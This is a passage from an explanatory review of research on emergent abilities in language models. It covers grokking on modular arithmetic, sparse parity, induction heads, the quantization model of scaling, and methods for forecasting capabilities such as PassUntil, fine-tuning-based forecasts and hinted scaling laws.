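Many other reported jumps have not been tested with continuous metrics. Du and colleagues found a threshold on GSM8K and its Chinese translation, but scored both only by exact match, the metric most suspected of making gradual gains look sudden. Together, Schaeffer and colleagues, Du and colleagues, and Wu and Lo applied continuous scores to about a dozen language tasks, while Berti and colleagues count 137 emergent abilities in the 2022 survey. The 42 BIG-Bench tasks that emerged only in PaLM are especially hard to check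 because Google kept the model private.

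## Whether abilities form suddenly during training

Model families come in only a few sizes, but researchers can save a snapshot of a single network every few steps of training. They can also examine its parameters while its scores are still flat. On small artificial tasks, they have found long plateaus followed by quick improvement, even when they measured the loss, while the parameters changed steadily. One change of this kind also happens early in the training of ordinary language models. There is much less evidence about more complicated abilities in large models.

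### Late success at modular arithmetic

In arithmetic modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 90 + 10 = 3. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters on part of the table for an operation such as modular addition or division, and tested them on the rest. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so they had to learn from the examples alone that 5 comes after 4.

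In the best-known run, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly rose above chance for 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to reach the same level.

The delay is more remarkable than the speed of the rise, which looks much steeper on a logarithmic axis than on an ordinary one. The loss on unseen examples also got worse until about step 100,000 and then improved, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the delay.

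The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of data. Power and colleagues trained networks on different shares of the entries in a table for combining permutations of five objects. When the share was between 25% and 30%, each percentage point removed raised the typical time to success by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait about six times as long. With plenty of data, accuracy on seen and unseen examples rose roughly together.

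### What the network was doing in the meantime

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed the inner workings of such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these sums right, but it needed around 10,000 passes through them before it could do nearly all the others.

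The finished network handles each number as an angle on a dial, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. It first converts a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how fast the dial turns. It then combines them with a formula from school trigonometry,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. Finally, for each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 for the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

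One dial would barely separate the right answer from the closest wrong one, which also gets 0.998. The network uses five dials, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their results. A wrong answer that scores well on one dial scores worse on others. Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting frequencies from the network's output. Deleting any of the five did serious damage, while deleting any of the other 51 did none.

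Once they knew the five frequencies, they could go back through the snapshots and measure how far the algorithm had developed. One measure, restricted loss, keeps only those frequencies in the output and tests how well the network does with them. The other, excluded loss, removes them and tests how well the network still does on its training sums. Training went through three phases:

| Passes through the data | Loss on unseen sums | Change inside the network |
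|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | It memorises the training sums without using the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | It relies more and more on the five frequencies, even for sums it has memorised |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | It loses the memorised answers |

The algorithm was therefore largely in place before the network could solve sums it hadn't seen. Nanda and colleagues think weight decay, a rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, drives both later phases, because the algorithm needs smaller parameters than a memorised table. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their networks never generalised. But weight decay can't be the only cause of grokking, because Power and colleagues used none in their division run.

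Barak had compared hidden improvement to that of an athlete whose jumps get higher before he clears the hurdle. Restricted loss measures this kind of improvement, and researchers call such a measurement a progress measure. But nobody could have calculated it during the plateau, because the five frequencies it uses came from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to calculate when the drop would come.

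### Three bits out of fifty

In grokking, a network memorises first, but a plateau can also occur when there is nothing to memorise. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) gave networks strings of 50 bits, each +1 or −1, and trained them to output the product of three particular bits. Every training step used new strings, so the networks could not rely on memorising answers, and they had to learn which three bits mattered. There are 19,600 possible triples, and a network that has found only two of the right bits still does no better than chance, because their product matches the correct answer half the time.

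On most network designs, loss and accuracy stayed at the level of guessing for most of the run and then improved quickly. Two results suggest that training was not a random search through combinations. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any later one, but Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs on small versions of the task. The time to success also depended mainly on the network's starting parameters, and much less on which strings it received.

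They found instead that the average training update treats the weights (parameters) on the relevant bits slightly differently from the rest, and that repeated updates amplify the difference. This is easiest to follow in a simplified network that they analysed. It divides the bits into three groups, with one relevant bit in each, adds up the weighted bits in each group and multiplies the three sums. All weights start at 1. On average, training leaves the irrelevant weights alone and increases each relevant weight w at a rate equal to the product of the other two. Since all three are equal, this gives

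dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t)

With 17 bits in each group, the network's accuracy works out as follows:

| Time t | Weight on each relevant bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.4% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 52.6% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 64.9% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 98.1% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 100% |

The weight grows from the beginning, at an increasing rate. Accuracy hardly moves at first because the other 16 bits in a group usually outweigh the relevant one. Barak and colleagues prove that with many more irrelevant bits, nearly all of the training time passes before accuracy reaches even 51%. Scores during the plateau carry some information, but a tester would need about 70,000 strings to distinguish 50.4% accuracy from guessing.

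In the full networks, they tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew steadily while the loss looked flat, and it behaved differently when they trained a network on random answers. For tasks like this one, the steady progress that Schaeffer and colleagues look for exists, but rescoring the network's answers is a very poor way to find it.

### A bump in the loss of language models

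Ordinary language models also go through a sudden change. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. They use "in-context learning" to mean any improvement in prediction that comes from having more earlier text to use, which is broader than doing a task from examples. They measure it as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th.

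In models with two or more layers, this difference was below 0.15 early in training. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens and stayed there. At a difference of 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. During the same period, the overall training loss fell unusually fast, leaving a visible bump in its curve. Loss has no threshold, and this curve averages over many thousands of tokens, so neither a strict metric nor a small test can explain the change.

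The likely cause is a mechanism called an induction head. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the predicted probability of the token that followed it. If "leys" followed "Durs" earlier in the text, the head makes "leys" a more likely prediction after the next "Durs". During the change, models got much better at predicting such repetitions in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. They also got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley".

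Induction heads formed during the same period that in-context learning improved. In small models, Olsson and colleagues also found direct evidence that the heads cause in-context learning. An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, and one-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. When the researchers changed the design so that induction heads could form in a single layer, one-layer models developed both, and two-layer models developed them earlier than before. In trained models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

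The evidence from larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, is weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from these models, and they had only about 15 snapshots of each, with the amount of training roughly doubling between snapshots. Only about one snapshot can fall between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so the results can't show how abrupt the change was. In the small models, which had frequent snapshots, the change took place between about 1 and 3 billion tokens of a 10-billion-token run, which is quick compared with the rest of training but still about a fifth of the run.

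A more controlled experiment found the same pattern. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small network had to label an item using labelled examples in its input. Each input contained two of the five possible labels. The network first learned to choose at random between those two, and then its loss dropped suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed.

This ability appears at a particular point in training rather than at a particular model size. Models with 13 million and 13 billion parameters both reached a difference of about 0.4. The larger models predicted every token better, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. Size may still matter among very small models, since some of the smaller Pythia networks never learned to continue a repeated sequence.

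### Changes that average out

The induction-head bump is visible because so much text contains repetition. A change that helps with only a few tokens would barely affect the average loss. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes by tracking the loss on each example separately and by dividing it according to the direction in which training moved the parameters.

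The second division is needed because several changes can affect one example at once. Suppose that part of a training step lowers the loss on a token by 0.3 while another part raises it by 0.2. The token's own loss curve shows only a fall of 0.1. Kangaslahti and colleagues choose a set of perpendicular directions in which the loss curves most strongly, and estimate the contribution of each one as

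change in loss ≈ (slope of the loss in that direction) × (distance moved in that direction)

plus a correction for curvature. They then group together the tokens whose losses changed at similar times in the same direction.

The first test used a network with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss curves mostly sorted them by position in the answer, and at most 51% of any group involved carrying a one. When the loss was broken down by direction, that figure rose to 97%. The network had evidently learned carrying as a separate skill, but the ordinary loss curves did not show it.

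The average loss levelled off after about 1,000 steps. By the researchers' definition, 35.5% of the groups they found by direction had a breakthrough after that point, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. But the definition also counts gradual changes, because it dates a breakthrough to the moment when a curve bends most sharply, which even a gentle curve has. The percentage therefore shows that a good deal of learning continued after the average levelled off, but not how abrupt it was. The plotted curves are better evidence of abruptness, since some of them do change suddenly.

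A second network had 40 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia. Some of its groups matched points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along one direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename something just mentioned and rose for similar-looking items in lists, and later both trends reversed. Opposing trends like these cancel in an average, much as those for Wu and Lo's easy and hard questions did across model sizes.

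### How steps add up to a smooth curve

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose an explanation for how the total loss can fall smoothly even if many abilities form suddenly. They suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, and that a network either has or lacks each one. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.

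Suppose that each token requires just one skill, and that the share of tokens requiring skill k is

p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is now a positive number. A token has loss b before the network learns its skill and a lower loss a afterwards. Once the network has learned the first n skills, only the later ones still cost anything extra, so the average loss is

L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

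The sum of k^−(α+1) over all k greater than n is about n^−α/α, which gives

L(n) − a ∝ n^−α

This is a power law, although every skill arrived in a single step. The table shows how the steps disappear from view when α is 0.4:

| Skills learned | Tokens whose skill is still missing | Share of tokens the next skill fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.002% |
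| 10,000 | 2% | 0.00008% |

The same reasoning applies to model size and training time. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, a network with ten times as many parameters can hold ten times as many skills, and the loss falls with the number of parameters N as N^(−α). If rarer skills take proportionally longer to learn, the loss falls with the number of training steps S as S^(−α/(α+1)).

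Michaud and colleagues built a task that fits these assumptions by combining 500 versions of the three-bit puzzle. Each version had its own three bits to find among 100, and some versions came up far more often than others. The loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each. The average loss across all versions followed a smooth power law as the researchers increased training time, data or network size.

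In a world like this, both sides of the dispute would be partly right. The same process would produce the smooth loss that Ganguli and colleagues describe and the sudden abilities that Wei and colleagues describe. Scores would jump on a benchmark that depends on one skill, or on several that networks learn at about the same point. They would rise gradually on a benchmark that draws on skills from all along the sequence, as they do on many BIG-Bench tasks. Averaging over enough different skills would remove the jumps, but choosing a smoother metric would not.

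It is much less certain whether real language is like this. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The theory can accommodate this if most tokens depend on many skills at once, but it is then hard to distinguish from the simpler idea that learning is gradual. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in discrete pieces. They also had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

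They tried to find the pieces directly by grouping tokens on which the smallest model's parameters would receive similar updates. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. According to the theory, the sizes of the groups should fall off with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured value was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the test was too imprecise to be strong evidence for or against the theory.

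*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) later reported that the quantization model predicts well how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. With α at 0.4, the quantization model predicts that the hundredth skill takes about 630 times as long to learn as the first. In an alternative "domino" model, skills are learned one after another at a regular pace, so the hundredth takes only 100 times as long. The domino model matches published scaling laws better, although the researchers do not claim that it fully describes scaling. It still treats skills as separate and changes only their timing, so the quantization model's error is not evidence that learning is continuous.

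### From small tasks to large models

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) lists skill quantization and sparse parity as "solvable models of emergence". They are solvable because the task's designer knows exactly what there is to learn. Nobody knows this for language, and some of the results carry over to it better than others.

Grokking in its original form, with a long gap between memorising examples and generalising from them, carries over least to other settings. It requires a network to go through a small set of examples many times, whereas Olsson and colleagues' language models never saw the same text twice. It also depends on how training is set up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it from the arithmetic tasks where it was first seen. Grokking is not peculiar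 to neural networks, since Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, a simple statistical method. It is not typical of neural networks either, as *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that researchers have seen it in only a limited number of classification tasks.

The sudden drop in loss can also occur without a gap between seen and unseen sums. When Nanda and colleagues gave their network enough data, the gap disappeared, but the loss on both still fell sharply after a number of passes. Sparse parity shows the same drop even when no examples are repeated. Large models could have similar plateaus on skills that give no reward for partial knowledge, but few people have looked closely enough to know. The method of Kangaslahti and colleagues needs very frequent snapshots and a compute-intensive calculation on each, and they expect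 that larger models may require a version that uses less compute.

Direct observations of larger models are mixed. *Emergent abilities and grokking* reports that at some point in its training, OpenAI's first GPT model (2018) became noticeably better at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, without any training on that task. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), a study of Meta's OPT models by Xia and colleagues, found that scores on some BIG-Bench tasks rose suddenly when finished models of different sizes were compared. During training, scores on those same tasks varied a great deal from one snapshot to the next, but the models learned the tasks gradually. In Du and colleagues' snapshots, MMLU scores also climbed slowly after beginning to rise at a particular loss. AlphaZero's grasp of human chess concepts likewise developed over tens of thousands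 of training steps.

These gradual curves do not rule out sudden changes in individual skills. A BIG-Bench task or an exam on 57 subjects probably requires many skills, and if a model acquired each one abruptly but at a different time, its score would still rise slowly. But the curves do show that performance on a task can jump between one model size and the next without jumping during the training of any of the models involved. This weakens the inference, often made from the small experiments, that a jump between model sizes reflects a jump during training.

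## Whether new abilities can be predicted from smaller models

How well a rise in scores can be predicted depends more on whether existing models already show part of it than on how steep it is. When they do, researchers have often predicted the scores of larger models well. If every existing model still scores at chance, researchers have to find signs of the ability that don't show up in ordinary scores.

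### From compute to loss to score

The usual forecast has two steps. Researchers train a series of small models and fit a scaling law such as

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the floor. The curve gives the expected loss of a larger model. They then fit a second curve that relates loss to the score on a task, and read off the score at the expected loss. A common choice for the second curve is S-shaped, because a score s can't go below 0 or above 1:

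log(s / (1 − s)) = u − vL

The first step is usually reliable if the larger model is trained in the same way. The second often fails when the small models get almost everything wrong. Suppose two small models have losses of 2.5 and 2.4, and the first step gives a loss of 2.1 for the large one. On a test of 200 questions, the weaker small model gets one right and the stronger one gets two. The S-curve through these points gives a forecast of 8% for the large model. If two lucky guesses had raised the stronger small model's count to four, the forecast would be 58%.

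Real forecasts can miss by even more. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, using model size in place of loss. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the curve predicted a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%.

The second curve can also stop applying when developers change the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same loss have similar abilities even if they differ in size, design or how they split text into tokens, but only if they were trained on the same data. Companies often change their training data between model generations.

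### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known early forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI very accurately predicted its final loss, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The loss was measured on some of the company's own code, which was not in the training data.

OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python programs. This forecast used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI registered it before training finished. It went straight from compute to success, with the formula

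−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where a problem's pass rate is the share of attempts that solve it. OpenAI divided the problems into six groups by difficulty and made a forecast for each. The published graph, for the third-easiest group, shows a very close match. OpenAI reports that the other forecasts did almost as well, except that GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest group.

This impressive extrapolation predicted how much more often GPT-4 would succeed at a task the small models could already do occasionally, not whether it would gain a new ability. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and the method required every small model to solve each remaining problem at least once in a large number of attempts.

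An accurate forecast of the average log pass rate also does not by itself determine the benchmark score, which is usually the average pass rate. A model that solves one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time has the same average log pass rate as a model that solves both 3% of the time, but the first succeeds on 45% of attempts overall and the second on only 3%.

OpenAI conceded that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge a bet by its odds when the outcome is misleading. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on the test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

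### Counting rare successes

OpenAI did not publish its full method. Later that year, *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described an open method called PassUntil. The tester keeps sampling answers to a question until the model gets it right r times, usually once or twice. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. A model that first succeeds on attempt 20,000 has an estimated rate of 0.005%, which an ordinary test would almost certainly record as zero. The researchers stopped after 100,000 attempts.

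They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and other text. They then forecast the largest model's results from the smaller ones, with a separate curve for each question:

| Test | Training text | Forecast success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval | Mixture | 4.40% | 4.28% |
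| Date Understanding | Mixture | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie | Mixture | 0.311% | 0.261% |

Fitting questions separately helped on three of the four tests, because models improve on easy and hard questions at different sizes. With a single curve for the whole test, the first forecast would have been 6.55%.

The results are good evidence that tiny success rates can grow in an orderly way while ordinary scores stay flat. They are weaker evidence that forecasts work for much larger models, since the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest. Its success rate was also below 0.4% on two of the tests, so those forecasts did not reach the point where the ability becomes useful. PassUntil is of little use on multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, which hides any small gain.

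Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which the model had to learn an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success grew faster and faster relative to the scaling formula. On the other three, the smallest models failed so often that there were too few data points to judge. Hu and colleagues proved that needing several steps would not cause this acceleration if each step followed the formula, because the hardest step would slow the growth.

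The researchers suggest instead that a network may contain two mechanisms for the same task. One works better in small models but improves slowly, while the other starts out worse and improves faster. Measurements of small models mostly reflect the slow mechanism, so a forecast based on them will be too low once the fast one overtakes it. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the results better, but the researchers fitted it afterwards and did not use it to make a forecast.

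### Why the wrong options matter

The metric explanation for emergence suggests that researchers could predict when a harsh score will rise by extending the smooth curve underneath it. All three researchers behind that explanation later joined a larger team to find out why this is hard. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced each step in the calculation of a multiple-choice score.

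Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the probability that the model gives to the text of the right option, out of everything it could write next. The tester then divides this by the total probability of the listed options and counts the answer as correct if the right option has the largest share. These last two steps also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options.

A question with two options illustrates the problem. The remaining probability goes to text that is not one of the options:

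| Model | Right option | Wrong option | Right option's share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.12 | 45% | 0 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.25 | 44% | 0 |
| Large | 0.30 | 0.28 | 52% | 1 |

The probability of the right option rises steadily across the small, medium and large models, from 0.10 to 0.20 to 0.30. But the score stays at 0 until the large model, because the wrong option also becomes more probable. If the wrong option had stayed at 0.12, the medium model would have been correct. Someone who knew only the right option's probabilities therefore could not tell when the answer would change.

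A smoother metric doesn't solve this. The Brier score, for which lower is better, gets slightly worse between the small and medium models, from 0.30 to 0.31, even though the probability of the right option doubles. It then improves to 0.23 for the large model.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect in five model families on a range of multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the right option. When the score was that option's share of the total probability given to the listed options, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40%. The Brier score gave similar results to this share, and accuracy was more weakly correlated with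 compute. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

Averaging over many questions does not fully remove the problem. A shift in probability from one wrong option to another may change the answer on one question but not on another, so the effects need not cancel out. The researchers suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. They found that right and wrong options tend to become more probable together, which might help. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

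These correlations show where information about scale is lost, but they don't measure the error in forecasts for a whole benchmark. They do undercut Schaeffer's confidence in 2023 that people would see artificial general intelligence coming.

### How often the curves are regular

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks to check how often the relationship between loss and score is simple enough to extrapolate. It found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores changed direction, varied too much, showed no trend, fell as loss improved, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

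Another method might still predict some of the tasks outside the 39%. Lourie and colleagues looked for a close fit to one simple type of curve, and counted S-shaped rises as irregular because they are hard to extend from their early part. The results also come from one earlier project's choice of tasks and models.

Changing the setup can also change the curve. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two projects had both used and found that the projects' trends clearly differed on three. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one project's scores changed direction as loss fell, while the other's improved steadily. The first project had used fewer answer options, among other differences. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one project's models seemed to show no trend only because their losses were too similar.

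The results can also depend on which text researchers use to measure loss. On one reading task, models trained on a dataset called RedPajama appeared to improve sooner than models trained on another dataset, C4, when the researchers measured loss on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code, even though the models and their scores on the task were the same.

More recent results are more encouraging. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that a curve relating loss to accuracy fitted all 14 popular benchmarks it examined with low error. Fitting known results well is easier than forecasting new ones well, and popular benchmarks may be more regular than others. The two findings need not conflict, because the later study used losses on several kinds of text instead of a single average.

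Keeping more detail seems to help. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens, without a fixed formula for the curve. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves. It also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data. Because it uses earlier accuracy, it has less information to use when an ability has not yet begun to appear. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* points out that researchers had not tested the earlier methods on hard tasks such as graduate-level science or olympiad programming.

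### Fine-tuning small models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, addressed the hardest case, in which every available model scores at chance. They found that fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a particular task, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples make it appear in even weaker ones. They measured how the point at which the ability appears shifts as the number of examples falls, and used this to estimate where that point would be for models given only a few examples in the prompt.

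Their formula for the score has a loss threshold E, as Du and colleagues' formula does, and rises in a straight line once the loss falls below it:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The starting point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are fitted constants. To make the forecast, they set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models. They used snapshots of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance, to forecast when the ability would appear in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the estimated starting point was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the strongest snapshots to see how early the method would have worked:

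| Test | Compute at which the ability appeared, relative to the strongest model used in the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These leads are real but short. Snell and colleagues contrast them with the thousandfold lead in OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast, which covered problems that small models could already sometimes solve. The leads could be shorter on new tasks, because the researchers compared several formulas on the same four tests. One GSM8K forecast also failed, even though it fell between two that succeeded.

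Developers could use the method to compare sources of training data without training a large model on each. The second version of OpenLLaMA was trained on different data from the first, and the method, applied to its small models, correctly predicted that it would begin to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first version.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for Llama 2 models larger than any Meta had released. The released models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS. The method suggested that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, because Meta did not release a model of that size. Small errors in loss can matter a lot for forecasts about large models, since the gap between 70 and 325 billion parameters corresponded to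 a difference of only about 0.15 in loss.

### Learning from other models' scores

Training a series of models is expensive, but researchers can use models that are already public. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. Three measures that combine the benchmark scores accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, which is close to an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, this measure rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, although some families got much more ability than others from the same compute.

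The researchers used these measures in place of compute and fitted S-curves to the scores on other tasks. Four of these were BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With so many models, the jumps became smooth curves. The weaker models, some scoring only slightly above chance, were often enough to locate the steep part of the curve. Forecasts from compute alone were much worse, as one would expect when model families differ so much in efficiency.

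Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and promised to check them on future models. By September they had checked them on 20, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the curves predicted the results accurately. This is strong evidence that the curves do more than fit old results.

However, each prediction was based on the new model's own scores on standard benchmarks. The check therefore tested whether some of a model's abilities can be inferred from others once the model exists. To forecast the abilities of an untrained model, a developer would first have to predict its benchmark scores from compute, and any error in those scores would carry over into the forecast.

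The same approach used weaker models' results on tests of computer agents to predict GPT-4's results, with programming ability as one of the most useful inputs. It also predicted how much larger models would gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Berti and colleagues describe a related method that uses simpler tasks as substitutes for a harder one. Its developers found that emergent abilities were harder to predict than others but still partly predictable.

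### Giving small models hints

In November 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues published a method that makes the task easier until small models can do some of it. They give the model part of a worked solution, either the beginning or a version with some words hidden. Alternatively, they let a stronger model influence the choice of each token. They repeat the test with different amounts of help and fit a single curve to all the results:

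score = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm of training compute or model size, H is the amount of help, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-curve. F is a floor for models that nearly always fail, while A and B set the top and bottom of the S-curve. In the sum inside the brackets, help substitutes for scale. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 4, half a unit of help would have the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. Small models with a lot of help can then show the part of the curve that large models will reach without help, and setting H to 0 gives the forecast. Jones had used the size of a Hex board in much the same way.

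The main test used Delphi, a series of models from an open project called Marin, all built to the same recipe. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the curve to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP and forecast the GSM8K score of one trained with 10^23. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the real score, 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points.

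Across five model families and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points with ordinary curves to 4.3 with hints. The error on the Qwen2.5 forecast fell from 88 points to 3. These forecasts reached much further ahead than those made with fine-tuning, although the two methods were tested on different models and targets.

For most amounts of compute, the researchers averaged the scores of three Delphi models trained with different random seeds. With only one seed at each size, the average error of forecasts made with a stronger model's help rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. This fits the finding in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that small models of the same size can gain or miss an ability by chance.

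The large models' scores already existed when van Adrichem and colleagues developed the method, so the test was less demanding than a forecast made in advance. Only Delphi was designed as a series for studying scale. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every problem, and a forecaster has to know which ability to test for.

### Forecasts made before the result

Marin publicly forecast the loss of its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters, before training it. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a description of one of the smaller models, reports that the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and needed only a three-hundredth of the compute. Marin also used a two-step method to forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. Because the smaller Delphi models scored at chance, the second step relied on the relationship between loss and accuracy in other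 developers' models.

A second forecast was for a model with 129 billion parameters that uses only 16 billion of them for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast loss as 2.252. The final loss was lower, so the model did better than forecast, but the difference is still a forecasting error. Both results support the first step of the two-step method but provide little evidence about the harder step of predicting abilities from loss.

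Other forecasts predict when an ability will form during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds. Induction heads, which let a model continue repeated text, depend on an earlier component that passes along information about the previous token. Howe used the time when this component formed to forecast when each model would gain the ability to continue repeated text. The predicted order in which the models gained this ability matched the actual order almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The forecasts typically came 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of the training run.

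Howe recorded the predictions and the rules for judging them before collecting the data, then tried to make the method fail. In one experiment, the earlier component was useful for a different reason, and the models could not develop the predicted ability. The simple warning sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs. A stricter rule that combined several signs of the mechanism gave no false alarms and still put the successful runs in the right order. Howe limits the claim to small models and to abilities whose precursors researchers already know.

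## Which measure counts: chess ratings, games won and practical thresholds

To forecast an ability, researchers first have to choose which quantity to forecast. In chess, the same improvement can look steady on one scale and sudden on another. The choice matters most in safety testing, because testers usually want to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all.

### One improvement on several scales

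Suppose a player's rating rises from 1200 to 2400 in equal steps of 200 points, and at each step the player meets an opponent rated 2000. The Elo formula gives the expected score per game. If we ignore draws and treat the games as independent, it also gives the chance of winning ten games in a row and the chance of winning at least one game out of ten:

| Rating | Expected score per game | Ten wins in a row | At least one win in ten |
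|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 0.01 | Almost 0 | 0.09 |
| 1400 | 0.03 | Almost 0 | 0.27 |
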